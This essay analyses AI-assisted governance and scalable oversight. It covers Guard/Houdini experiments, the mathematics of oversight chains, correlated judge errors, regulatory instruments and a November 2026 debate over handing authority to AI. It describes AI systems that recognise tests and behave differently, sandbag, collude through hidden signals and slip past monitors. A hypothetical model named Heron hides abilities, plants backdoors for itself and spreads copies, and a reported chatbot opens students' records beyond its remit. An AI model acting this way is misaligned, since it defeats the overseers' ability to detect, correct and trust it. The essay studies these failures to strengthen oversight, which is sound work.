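### The case for AI-assisted governance

*A Case for Superhuman Governance, using AI*, an essay addressed to the effective altruism community, argues that AI could hold institutions to standards no human staff can meet. Nobody can guarantee that a team of 20 officials will refuse bribes and tell the truth 99.99% of the time, but "AI watchers" with no executive powers could monitor the team's communications and flag possible misconduct. People and AI also fail in different ways, so few tricks would fool both.

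The essay proposes raising standards in steps. A government starts with strict rules that let companies develop AI only within narrow limits. To get permission for more, companies build better tools for governing themselves, and regulators and auditors adopt some of those tools. Regulators then revise the rules based on what they have learned, and the cycle repeats.

One objection is that putting AI into government could make an AI takeover easier. The essay answers that overseers can begin with very limited systems and give AI a larger role only as confidence grows. It also accepts that officials may trust the tools too much, and recommends telling them clearly about the tools' limits. That recommendation is weak, because the doctors who had taken a course in evaluating AI output still followed many of the errors planted in ChatGPT's responses.

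The strongest argument for using AI to help oversee AI is that checking work is often easier than doing it. A completed sudoku takes a minute to check, even if it took an hour to solve. If oversight is like this, the helper can be considerably less capable than the system it checks. Computer-checked proofs are the extreme case, but researchers have tried to get a similar advantage for questions without formal answers. In a method called debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. A debater that spots a false step in a long argument can point to it, so the judge has to assess only that step. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites mathematical guarantees for one form of debate, though such guarantees hold only for questions that break down into steps a judge can assess.

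Checking other kinds of work is as hard as doing it, or harder. Someone can hide a flaw in one spot in a large program, and the reviewer then has to search the whole program for it. Judging a ten-year economic plan may take as much knowledge as writing one.

### Guards and Houdinis

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how oversight depends on the capability gap. They matched language models of different strength against each other in four games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or stop a "Houdini", and used the results to give each model an Elo rating for each role. Elo ratings come from chess, where a 400-point gap separates a strong club player from a grandmaster.

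They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. They assumed that skill at a game stays flat until a player is able enough to play at all, then rises with general ability, and eventually levels off. Comparing the slopes of the rising parts shows which side gains more from greater general ability.

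The table shows their estimates for a Houdini whose general ability is 400 points above the Guard's.

| Game | The Guard's task | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers discuss and vote to expose one secret killer | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer looks for a flaw that a model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
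| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

These figures come from the fitted lines and assume the Guard can work through intermediate models where that helps. Debate's 51.7% is much higher than the figures for the other games, but it is almost no better than guessing, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

More encouragingly, extra ability helped Guards more than Houdinis in Mafia, Debate and Wargames, which suggests that oversight gets easier if both sides improve together. In Backdoor Code, extra ability helped Houdinis more, but mainly by letting them write more backdoors that worked, and stronger Houdinis' working backdoors were no harder to spot.

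The games are far simpler than real oversight. The researchers told the models to deceive, another model decided whether the AI in the wargame had escaped, and many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person. The percentages are therefore poor estimates of the risk of losing control of a real system, but better evidence that the same gap in general ability can matter much more in one task than in another.

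*Thinking Out Loud* (Coffey, Odoi and colleagues, 2026) built on this work by testing the sale of a used car. The seller, an AI agent, had instructions to hide a failing transmission that would cost about $6,000 to replace. A monitor model read the seller's private reasoning and warned the buyer, another AI agent, when it detected concealment. Buyers walked away more often after such warnings, even though the monitor had only about 2 billion parameters and one of the sellers had 235 billion. But weaker buyers often couldn't turn a warning into a fair counter-offer, and some accepted exploitative deals anyway. A regulator could have the same trouble if an AI helper raised an alarm that no official knew how to act on.

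*The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which weak models could judge strong ones in some settings, but not when the capability gap became too large. Companies use AI to monitor their agents, but more elaborate schemes such as debate remain largely experimental. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a frontier company using such schemes in production.

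### What the checking advantage is worth

Successful oversight depends heavily on whether checking is easier than doing, as the Elo formula shows. If the system is d points stronger than its overseer at the game they are playing, the overseer succeeds with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)). At a gap of 400 points, this is 1/11, or about 9%.

The overseer could try to close the gap with a chain, first checking a system 200 points stronger than itself and then using that system to check one another 200 points stronger. Each step succeeds 24% of the time and both have to succeed, so the chain works only 6% of the time, which is worse than a single attempt.

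Now suppose checking is 300 points easier than evading. A single step across the 400-point gap is then like playing an opponent 100 points stronger, and succeeds 36% of the time. In the chain, the overseer is effectively 100 points stronger at each step, so each step succeeds 64% of the time and the whole chain 41%.

| Checking advantage | Success against an equally able system | One step of 400 points | Two steps of 200 points |
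|---|---|---|---|
| −200 (evading is easier) | 24% | 3% | 0.8% |
| 0 | 50% | 9% | 6% |
| 174 | 73% | 21% | 21% |
| 300 | 85% | 36% | 41% |
| 600 | 97% | 76% | 83% |

A chain of two helps only if the overseer's advantage is at least about 174 points. Below that, the smaller gap at each step doesn't make up for having to win twice. Adding more links doesn't always help. With an advantage of 300 points, a chain of three succeeds 38% of the time, slightly less than a chain of two. If the total gap doubles to 800 points with the same advantage, the best chain has four links and succeeds only 17% of the time.

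Even 41% is far too low for a dangerous system. To reach 99% across a 400-point gap, the overseer would need an advantage of roughly 1,120 points. It would then miss only about one in 630 violations by a system as capable as itself. Software that checks proofs may well be that reliable, but a judge of business plans or political advice surely isn't.

Oversight also has to keep succeeding. Engels and colleagues point out that if any single failure causes a permanent loss of control, the chance of remaining in control falls exponentially. If a company builds a new generation of models every two months and oversight has a 95% chance of working for each generation, the chance that it has never failed falls to 50% after about 27 months.

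Overseers can, however, increase their advantage over the system they are examining by reading its logs and written reasoning, running many copies of the AI that helps them, and requiring the system to work in small steps that are easy to check. The system usually has none of these privileges. This is a good reason to design oversight around tasks that are easy to check, but it leaves open what a regulator should do about those that are hard to check.

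### Helpers that make the same mistakes

The formula treats each check as independent, but two AI models may fail on the same cases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Agreement on wrong answers was higher between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even those from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer over 99% of the time when both were wrong, although the companies had disclosed no connection.

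An AI judge that makes the same mistake as the model it checks will mark the mistake as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially models from their own provider. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' errors become more alike as the models improve. AI checkers would then become less independent of the models they check as people came to rely on them more.

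A natural remedy is to use a checker from another company. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 open models by counting how often two models both accepted the same false claim. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept a false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

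If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept 4% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, the average Gorbett and colleagues found within model families using one of their methods, both will accept 9.8%. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation to 0.26, which would reduce the figure in this example to 8.2%. Halving each model's error rate to 10% while keeping the correlation at 0.36 would reduce it from 9.8% to 4.2%. In Gorbett and colleagues' data, pairing across families lowered the share that both models accepted only from 9.8% to 8.9% with this method, and slightly raised it with another.

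Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding that nine frontier judges provide only about as much independent information as two votes. Adding a different kind of judge may not help much either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that specialised grading models and ordinary language models tended to err in the same places.

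Overseers can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers, by checking whether models contradict themselves. If two models both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and also that it is larger, they must share an error. But if both consistently say that 61 is larger, the check can't distinguish their error from a correct answer. It therefore reveals least about the most consistent models, which are the ones an overseer would most like to use.

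These experiments concern honest mistakes on fairly simple questions. For such mistakes, a checker's accuracy seems to matter more than its independence, so a regulator should probably choose the best checker available, even one from the same company, but should choose differently when the concern is deliberate deception.

### Leniency and collusion

A helper can also notice a problem and fail to report it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) describes how AI monitors judge the same action more leniently when it appears to be their own. The effect was largest for incorrect code and harmful actions on a computer, the cases where a monitor is most useful. An overseer who relied on the monitor would miss the harm even if the monitor had no plan to deceive.

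Copies of one model might also cooperate against their overseer. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a legal proposal, cites experiments in which AI agents exchanged hidden signals in ordinary-looking text. It suggests the law could require an AI component that helps with oversight to run on a different model from the agent it oversees. That would reduce both self-preference and the risk of collusion between copies, but it would do much less to reduce errors that different models share.

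A regulator may need both the strongest model available, to find mistakes, and an older or simpler model that people have had more time to examine, to watch for sabotage. The second model would be easier to trust but further behind the system it checks in capability, so it would rely more on work being easier to check than to do.

### Who has the best models

A regulator can use a frontier model only if a company lets it. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates. They said both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff have debated whether to keep future frontier models internal. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company is also responsible for its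 own use of models.

Suppose again that checking has an advantage of 300 points. A regulator whose AI helper is as capable as the company's newest model succeeds 85% of the time. If the regulator has only a public model, its success rate falls to 64% when that model is 200 points behind and 36% when it is 400 points behind. Keeping models internal may prevent misuse by the public, but it leaves outside overseers with weaker tools.

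Access to the newest model would close that gap, but the regulator would then be checking a system with a copy of itself. A rival company's best model would be more independent, though the rival might refuse to provide it or might gain from a harsh verdict. The regulator could use both models and investigate wherever they disagreed. It could run them on the companies' premises to limit the risk of theft, as long as its own staff controlled the tests.

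Access is mainly a legal problem. In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, the AI auditor Anna August (2026) describes a university chatbot that was meant to answer general questions, such as those about the academic calendar, but had started opening students' personal records. The engineers fixed it and kept no official record, and outsiders know about it only because the university chose to hire an auditor. August wants the law to require companies to register frontier models before deployment, report incidents by a fixed deadline and admit independent auditors to their testing environments. A legislature could also give auditors the right to use the company's best model for the audit. OpenAI has already introduced what Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, calls "somewhat embedded evaluators", but a company can withdraw voluntary access.

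### The November dispute

If AI helpers become much better than the officials who use them, letting the helpers decide may seem sensible. AI leaders argued about this in public in November 2026. On 25 November, citing people familiar with internal discussions, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reportedly reason that people would be foolish, and perhaps morally wrong, to keep control once AI had proved better than humans at preventing disasters. Supporters compare this with self-driving cars, which they say people should prefer once statistics show that the cars are safer.

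Mills also cited earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, who said in a February interview that in life-critical and safety-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Amodei has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Anthropic replied that he has often advocated human control and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

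Other executives rejected a handover. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that nobody should be content with a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI called the idea of a gradual handover "terrible", according to Castro (2026) in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. Neither named Anthropic. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has described a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will take over the direction of society. In a lecture covered by The Harvard Crimson in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said that people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, whether or not they think it is good. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an employee of a large AI laboratory who said he did not prefer rule by AI but could see no other outcome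 once superintelligence existed.

On the day of the report, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender free will. He said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He said he opposes letting AI govern society but often favours letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with that criticism (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*).

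Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's post didn't address his earlier remarks. Williams (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that it is reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. In public, though, Amodei, Altman and Wang all say that people should stay in charge, but they disagree about whose conduct matches that position. Outsiders can't settle this from statements alone.

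### When assistance becomes delegation

Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is useful for cars and drugs, but AI-assisted oversight involves both. An AI that checks whether a company has met its licence conditions is completing a task that is part of governing.

Suppose an AI recommends a decision on each of 100 licence applications and is right about 95 of them. The official in charge rejects eight of its recommendations, correctly in two cases and wrongly in six. The office then gets 91 decisions right instead of 95, so her superiors could improve its results by telling her to accept every recommendation. She would still sign each decision, but the office would have delegated the decisions to the AI without any change in the law.

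An office can detect this point only if somebody later learns which decisions were right. A bank learns this about loan applications when it finds out who repaid. An office rarely learns it about a refused AI model, because nobody sees what the model would have done. An official who rejects the AI's advice in such a case can't show that she was right, even though she can easily see that accepting it would have saved time.

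Handing over decisions can still be reasonable, and legislatures already do it with central banks, whose work they can judge. Rost warns that a very capable AI might instead understand the officials far better than they understood it. Rost also cites the philosopher David Estlund's "expert/boss fallacy", the mistake of thinking that whoever knows best therefore has the right to rule. On this view, a government might knowingly accept 91 correct decisions instead of 95 to keep the official in charge. That could be reasonable for ordinary licences, but it is harder to defend if each wrong decision could kill thousands of people.

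Most handovers will probably be less deliberate. Fortunato (2026) argues in *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI* that each transfer of a task to an agent can be rational while formal authority gradually separates from effective control. A regulator could test for this by switching off its AI helper for a month every year. If the staff can no longer do the work, they cannot in practice use their formal power to dismiss the helper. Regular practice without AI would preserve some of their skill but slow decisions.

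AI that does exactly what it is told can also weaken accountability. One reader of the essay on superhuman governance replied that politicians now need thousands of officials to carry out their policies and give them information, which probably stops some terrible ideas. If AI did that work, a minister with a terrible idea would need the consent of far fewer people.

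## Which instruments fail first

Which instruments "fail first" depends on whether we ask which fails at the lowest level of AI capability, which fails without anyone noticing, which failure does the most damage, or which failures people can repair. Some failures are much easier to notice than others. An office that relies too heavily on its AI assistant may never find out that it has lost control, while a court that awards damages against a bankrupt firm finds out at once that the remedy has failed.

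### The weakest premise

An instrument protects people only if all its premises hold, so its chance of working is no higher than that of its weakest premise. Suppose a licensing system has four independent premises, three with a 95% chance of holding and one with a 40% chance. The system then has a 34% chance of working. Making the three strong premises certain would raise this only to 40%, while improving the weak one to 60% would raise it to 51%. Rost applies a similar rule to political authority, under which an arrangement is inadequate if it fails any one of six conditions.

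A premise is necessary to an instrument only if nothing else could serve the same purpose. Enforcing speed limits seemed to require a policeman who could catch a speeding car, until Parliament required number plates that made cars traceable. An instrument whose premise fails may still restrain honest or clumsy firms.

The table applies the rule to each instrument, assuming that overseers have enough money, clear powers and the will to use them. Without that assumption, the companies' own safety frameworks would come first, because competition can make them fail however weak the AI is. The stage listed for each instrument is the stage in the domain where its overseer has to judge. The placements are judgements, and neighbouring rows could reasonably be swapped.

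| Instrument | Weakest premise | When it gives way | What would extend its life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | The model behaves in tests as it does in use | Late stage one | Tests copied from real work, retraining a copy, access to the network's internal activity |
| Human oversight duty | The overseer can tell good outputs from bad ones | End of stage one | Questions with exact answers, planted errors, readable reasoning |
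| Licence | The regulator can judge the evidence | Early stage two | Refusal in doubtful cases, waiting periods, a right to see all the evidence |
| Ban on a capability | Overseers can recognise the system in time | Early stage two | A fixed budget for tests, or a ban on activities that leave records |
| Treaty | Inspectors can tell whether forbidden research is going on | Stage two in AI research | Monitoring that is ready before the agreement starts |
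| Compute threshold | A dangerous ability takes a lot of training compute | At any stage, some years after the ability first appears | Lowering the threshold regularly, covering distilled models |
| Chip export controls | Officials know who ends up with the chips | At any stage, through smuggling | Chips that prove their location, more customs officers |
| Liability | The firm can pay for the harm | Stage two for catastrophes, much later for ordinary harms | Compulsory insurance, damages for near misses |
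| Ban on a use | Somebody can see the forbidden use | Stage two for manipulation, much later for visible harms | Records of what agents do and say |
| Shutdown order | Enforcers can reach every copy and overcome resistance | Stage three, or any stage once the weights are public | Unpublished weights, fallback systems for essential services |

Audits fail first because recognising a test takes much less ability than outperforming an expert, so a model can do it while it is still worse than its overseers at most of their work. The assumption that models can't recognise tests also gets weaker with each generation. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) cites research finding that this ability rises predictably with model size. Inattention weakens human oversight even earlier, but employers can do something about that.

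### How a failure of testing spreads

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) points out that regulators use test results to check compliance, sort systems into risk categories and approve their release. Invalid tests therefore undermine all three. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods. But *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) finds that the Act avoids defining what counts as a sufficient evaluation, which leaves much of that to the developers.

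Other instruments depend on tests less openly. A company's safety framework compares test scores with a threshold. A prosecutor enforcing a ban on a capability has to prove that the model has it. In a negligence case, clean test results may be the company's best defence. Even the EU's compute threshold partly depends on tests, because a developer can contest it with evidence about what the model can do.

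This shared dependence removes much of the benefit of having several instruments. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the usual argument for layers of protection: if ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, independently, they all fail together only once in ten billion cases. Suppose a licence, a company framework, a capability ban and a negligence rule each fail 10% of the time for independent reasons. All four would then fail together once in 10,000 cases. But if they also rely on the same tests, and the tests miss a dangerous model 20% of the time, all four fail together in at least 20% of cases. Adding a fifth instrument that doesn't use the tests and independently fails 10% of the time would lower this to about 2%. Strict liability and a proven limit on what an agent can spend are two such instruments.

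A failure of testing is also the hardest to notice. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) proves that an average score cannot show whether a model behaves differently in tests and in use. One model might misbehave half the time in every setting, while another always misbehaves in realistic settings but never in obvious tests. On an equal mix of the two settings, both would misbehave 50% of the time. More runs of the same mix would not distinguish them, so the auditor has to measure each setting separately.

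In one worked example, a model schemes against its developer in 5% of tests, and the developer claims that the rate in use is at most 10%. If recognising tests suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25%, and the claim is false even though the model passed. Licences and safety frameworks depend mostly on claims that a model rarely does something, which may be wrong for this reason. The problem doesn't affect claims that a model can do something, because the testers saw the model do it.

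The preceding figures are invented, but models often do recognize that they are being tested. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that Anthropic found internal signs of this recognition in about 26% of the problems in one programming benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations. Recognizing a test does not prove that a model behaves differently. To check whether it does, Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that auditors repeat each task in a setting that resembles ordinary use and remove the telltale cues one at a time. Auditors would have to keep changing their methods, because developers could train models, deliberately or not, to do well on any published version.

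### Damage and repair

A failed shutdown order probably does the most damage in a single case, because no other instrument can take over. Testing failures may do more damage in total, because they start earlier and keep officials from learning that they need the other instruments.

Some failures are also much easier to repair than others. Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how hard each would be to reverse. Four count as reversible: political influence by AI companies, states that refuse inspections, weak deterrence, and methods for fooling the monitors on chips. Three of these four are political. Barnett rates five others as almost impossible to reverse: continued progress in algorithms, new ways of building AI, the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, the release of such a model, and the release of a model that can sustain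 itself without people.

The irreversible items all consist of knowledge or software, which governments cannot recall once they have spread. Even a developer that deleted a dangerous model could not prove it to a rival state, because ordinary training places copies of the weights on many chips and saves intermediate versions, and nobody has found a way to verify that all of them are gone. A refusal to allow inspections, by contrast, need not be permanent. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

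### Rost's six regimes

In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost looks for signs of strain in arrangements that already exist. Rost asks the same six questions about each:

- **Legitimacy:** do those subject to its decisions get reasons they could reasonably accept?
- **Accountability:** can an independent body learn what happened, demand an explanation and impose consequences?
- **Corrigibility:** can outsiders correct or halt the AI system?
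- **Non-domination:** can the people affected effectively contest decisions?
- **Subsidiarity:** does authority lie at the lowest level that can use it effectively?
- **Resilience:** does the arrangement keep working if part of it fails?

The table's columns are ordered by how far the AI's ability exceeds that of its overseers, from least to most. Nuclear inspection is included only because people propose it as a model for AI.

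| Question | Sentencing software in US courts | FDA rules for medical AI | EU AI Act | Nuclear inspection (IAEA) | Britain's AISI | Companies' voluntary commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Failing |
| Accountability | Strained | Strong | Strained | Strong | Adequate | Failing |
| Corrigibility | Adequate | Strong | Adequate | Strained | Failing | Strained |
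| Non-domination | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Strained | Strained | Failing |
| Subsidiarity | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate | Strong | Adequate | Strained |
| Resilience | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate | Strained | Failing |

Rost concludes that legitimacy and non-domination strain more consistently than corrigibility and resilience. The proposed reason is that people must understand a decision before they can accept or contest it, while a regulator can order a shutdown without understanding the system. The reasoning is plausible, but the ratings support it only weakly. Non-domination is strained or failing in five of the six cases and legitimacy in four, compared with three each for accountability, corrigibility and resilience. The only "failing" rating outside the voluntary commitments is for corrigibility, at an institute with no legal power to block a model.

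Rost admits that the sample cannot separate the effect of capability from the effect of weak institutions. The most capable systems happen to have the weakest rules, and companies made their commitments voluntary because they preferred to. With nuclear inspection left out, the number of strained or failing ratings is 3, 1, 3, 4 and 6, from the smallest gap to the largest. Without the voluntary commitments, there is hardly a trend. Ordering the cases by the age of their institutions would fit about as well, because the FDA has been regulating since 1906. One person designed the framework and gave all 36 ratings, and Rost presents the patterns as hypotheses for other raters to test.

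The paper's other finding is that opacity, meaning whatever keeps overseers from seeing what they need to see, changes in kind as the gap grows:

| Kind of opacity | What gets in the overseer's way | Rost's example | Does disclosure help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | A firm keeps its method secret | Sentencing software | Yes |
| Complexity | There is too much to review | The FDA's 1,250 AI devices | Partly |
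| Regulatory | Standards bodies turn words like "fairness" into technical rules | EU AI Act | Partly |
| Epistemic | Nobody can count capabilities as inspectors count centrifuges | Nuclear inspection as a model for AI | No |
| Adversarial | The system detects tests and adapts to them | Britain's AISI | No |
| Self-referential | The firm designs, runs and interprets its own checks | Voluntary commitments | No |

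Rost draws the main boundary just before adversarial opacity, where the overseen party begins to respond to being watched. Adversarial opacity would remain even with excellent laws. But self-referential opacity seems out of place at the far end of a scale of capability, because a law requiring outside evaluators would largely remove it, however capable the models were.

An AI system that responds strategically to scrutiny should be harder to govern than a more capable system that doesn't react to it. A highly capable program that predicts protein shapes, for example, should remain governable through disclosure. If this is right, general ability is a poor guide to when audits will fail, and regulators should track how well models recognise tests.

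### Rival orderings

How long an instrument lasts depends only partly on how physical the thing it governs is. Audits would fail early, because testers cannot keep up with everything a model might do. Liability would last longer. Victims struggle to trace harm through a chain of agents, but liability can handle ordinary injuries long after people have stopped understanding the software that caused them. Compute controls would also last longer, because chips remain large, scarce and countable, but this applies only to developers at the frontier.

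Physical controls can also fail suddenly. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips to train today, and inspectors monitor every cluster of more than 16. If the number of chips needed falls tenfold each year, an unmonitored cluster of 16 will first be able to train the model in the same time after about 2.8 years. If it falls threefold each year, this will take about 5.9 years. Until then the inspectors find full compliance, and their records contain no sign that the control is about to become useless. Barnett thinks governments may recognise such a point of no return only after passing it, and therefore recommends acting early.

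An event in June 2026 gives some support to Rost's ordering, in which legitimacy strains before the power to correct. The US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those it employs, from its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that the order followed the discovery of a way around the models' safeguards that let people use them to look for software vulnerabilities. To be certain of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone within hours, according to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*.

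The order led Anthropic to disable its models, but officials gave weak reasons for it. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Disables Top-Tier AI Models After US Order Limiting Foreign Access* (2026), Anthropic said that officials had given it no specific details of their security concern, and it called the order disproportionate. Customers who lost access could hardly judge who was right. Officials could have published their reasons, so this problem came from secrecy and had little to do with the models' ability. The models also ran on computers that the company controlled, and neither the company nor the models resisted.

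Both orderings can be true because the power to stop a system and the knowledge of when to stop it fail at different times. Officials may still be able to shut a system down years after their tests have stopped being a reliable guide to when they should.

### One model under every instrument

Imagine that all the instruments are in force and a company trains a model called Heron to write software. At stage one, Heron is a worse programmer than the engineers who supervise it. Its training took 2 × 10^26 operations, so the company reports it in both the EU and California. The auditors retrain a copy of Heron on correct solutions written by engineers, which gives them a good idea of what it can do. They learn less about how it will behave in use, because it already recognises some of the tests. The regulator grants a licence. When Heron starts deleting a customer's database, an engineer sees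 it and presses stop, and the company pays $3 million for the lost data.

Two years later, at stage two, Heron 3 is better than any engineer at the company. Reviewers who reject its code usually turn out to be wrong, so they reject less and less of it. If it were hiding an ability, nobody could write the demonstrations that would bring it out. The licensing authority, the executives who apply the company's safety framework, and a prosecutor who is considering whether a ban covers the model all receive test results that show no problems, and they see no reason to act.

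In fact, Heron 3 has been installing backdoors for itself in customers' systems. A monitoring program built on another company's model detects odd network traffic, and within a week investigators trace it to the backdoors, which no single reviewer had caught. Officials order a shutdown, the company complies, and it can afford to compensate the customers. Meanwhile, a small firm has matched the original Heron with a hundredth of the compute, or 2 × 10^24 operations, which is below both reporting thresholds.

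At stage three, Heron 5 outperforms the investigators and their monitoring programs too, and its break-ins leave no unusual network traffic. The company still reports its training compute accurately, but the figure gives nobody a reason to worry. Officials could still cut the power to the data centre, but they have no grounds to do so until Heron 5 acts openly, and by then it may have copies elsewhere. If it then does $1 trillion of damage, no court can collect compensation.

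The story assumes that the model is hiding something. If every version of Heron were harmless, the audits, the reviewers and the licence would still fail at the same points, but nobody would get hurt. Years without a disaster would therefore be weak evidence that the instruments still worked.

### Whether institutions will adapt

Institutions rarely stay much the same while the model improves, though the story also assumes they do. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, and think people can stay in control of it without drastic policies. In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, also from the institute, they propose making society more resilient instead of taking extraordinary measures, and discuss why governments have been reluctant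 to invest in resilience.

Institutions can adapt if they notice a failure, survive it, and repair it before the next one. They did so with the motor car, when number plates made the speed limit enforceable. People could see the cars speeding, the country could survive a few years of poor enforcement, and the cars gained no ability to hide their plates.

AI has already tested the last condition. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) describes how universities responded to AI-written essays with detection software and new policies, while students looked for ways to evade detection. Each measure changed the behaviour it was meant to control. Early success in adapting may also mislead, because the effects of AI may arrive gradually only "at first", as the reply *AI is Not Normal Technology* puts it.

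The three conditions separate the instruments that can be adapted from those that can't fairly well. Courts and legislatures can probably adapt liability for ordinary harms and bans on visible uses, because victims complain and the damage is limited. They can also keep lowering a compute threshold, provided somebody tracks how quickly the compute needed for a given capability falls. Shutdown orders against a system that has spread worldwide fail the second condition, because society may not get another attempt. Audits fail the first condition, because when a model passes by deceiving its testers, they don't see a failure they could learn from.

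Regulators could create that missing signal by running an auditing game like AISI's every year and publishing how many of the sandbagging models the auditors caught. If the detection rate fell, everyone who relies on audits would know about the weakness before a real model exploited it. A high rate would offer only limited reassurance, since the organisers can plant only the kinds of deception they know how to build.
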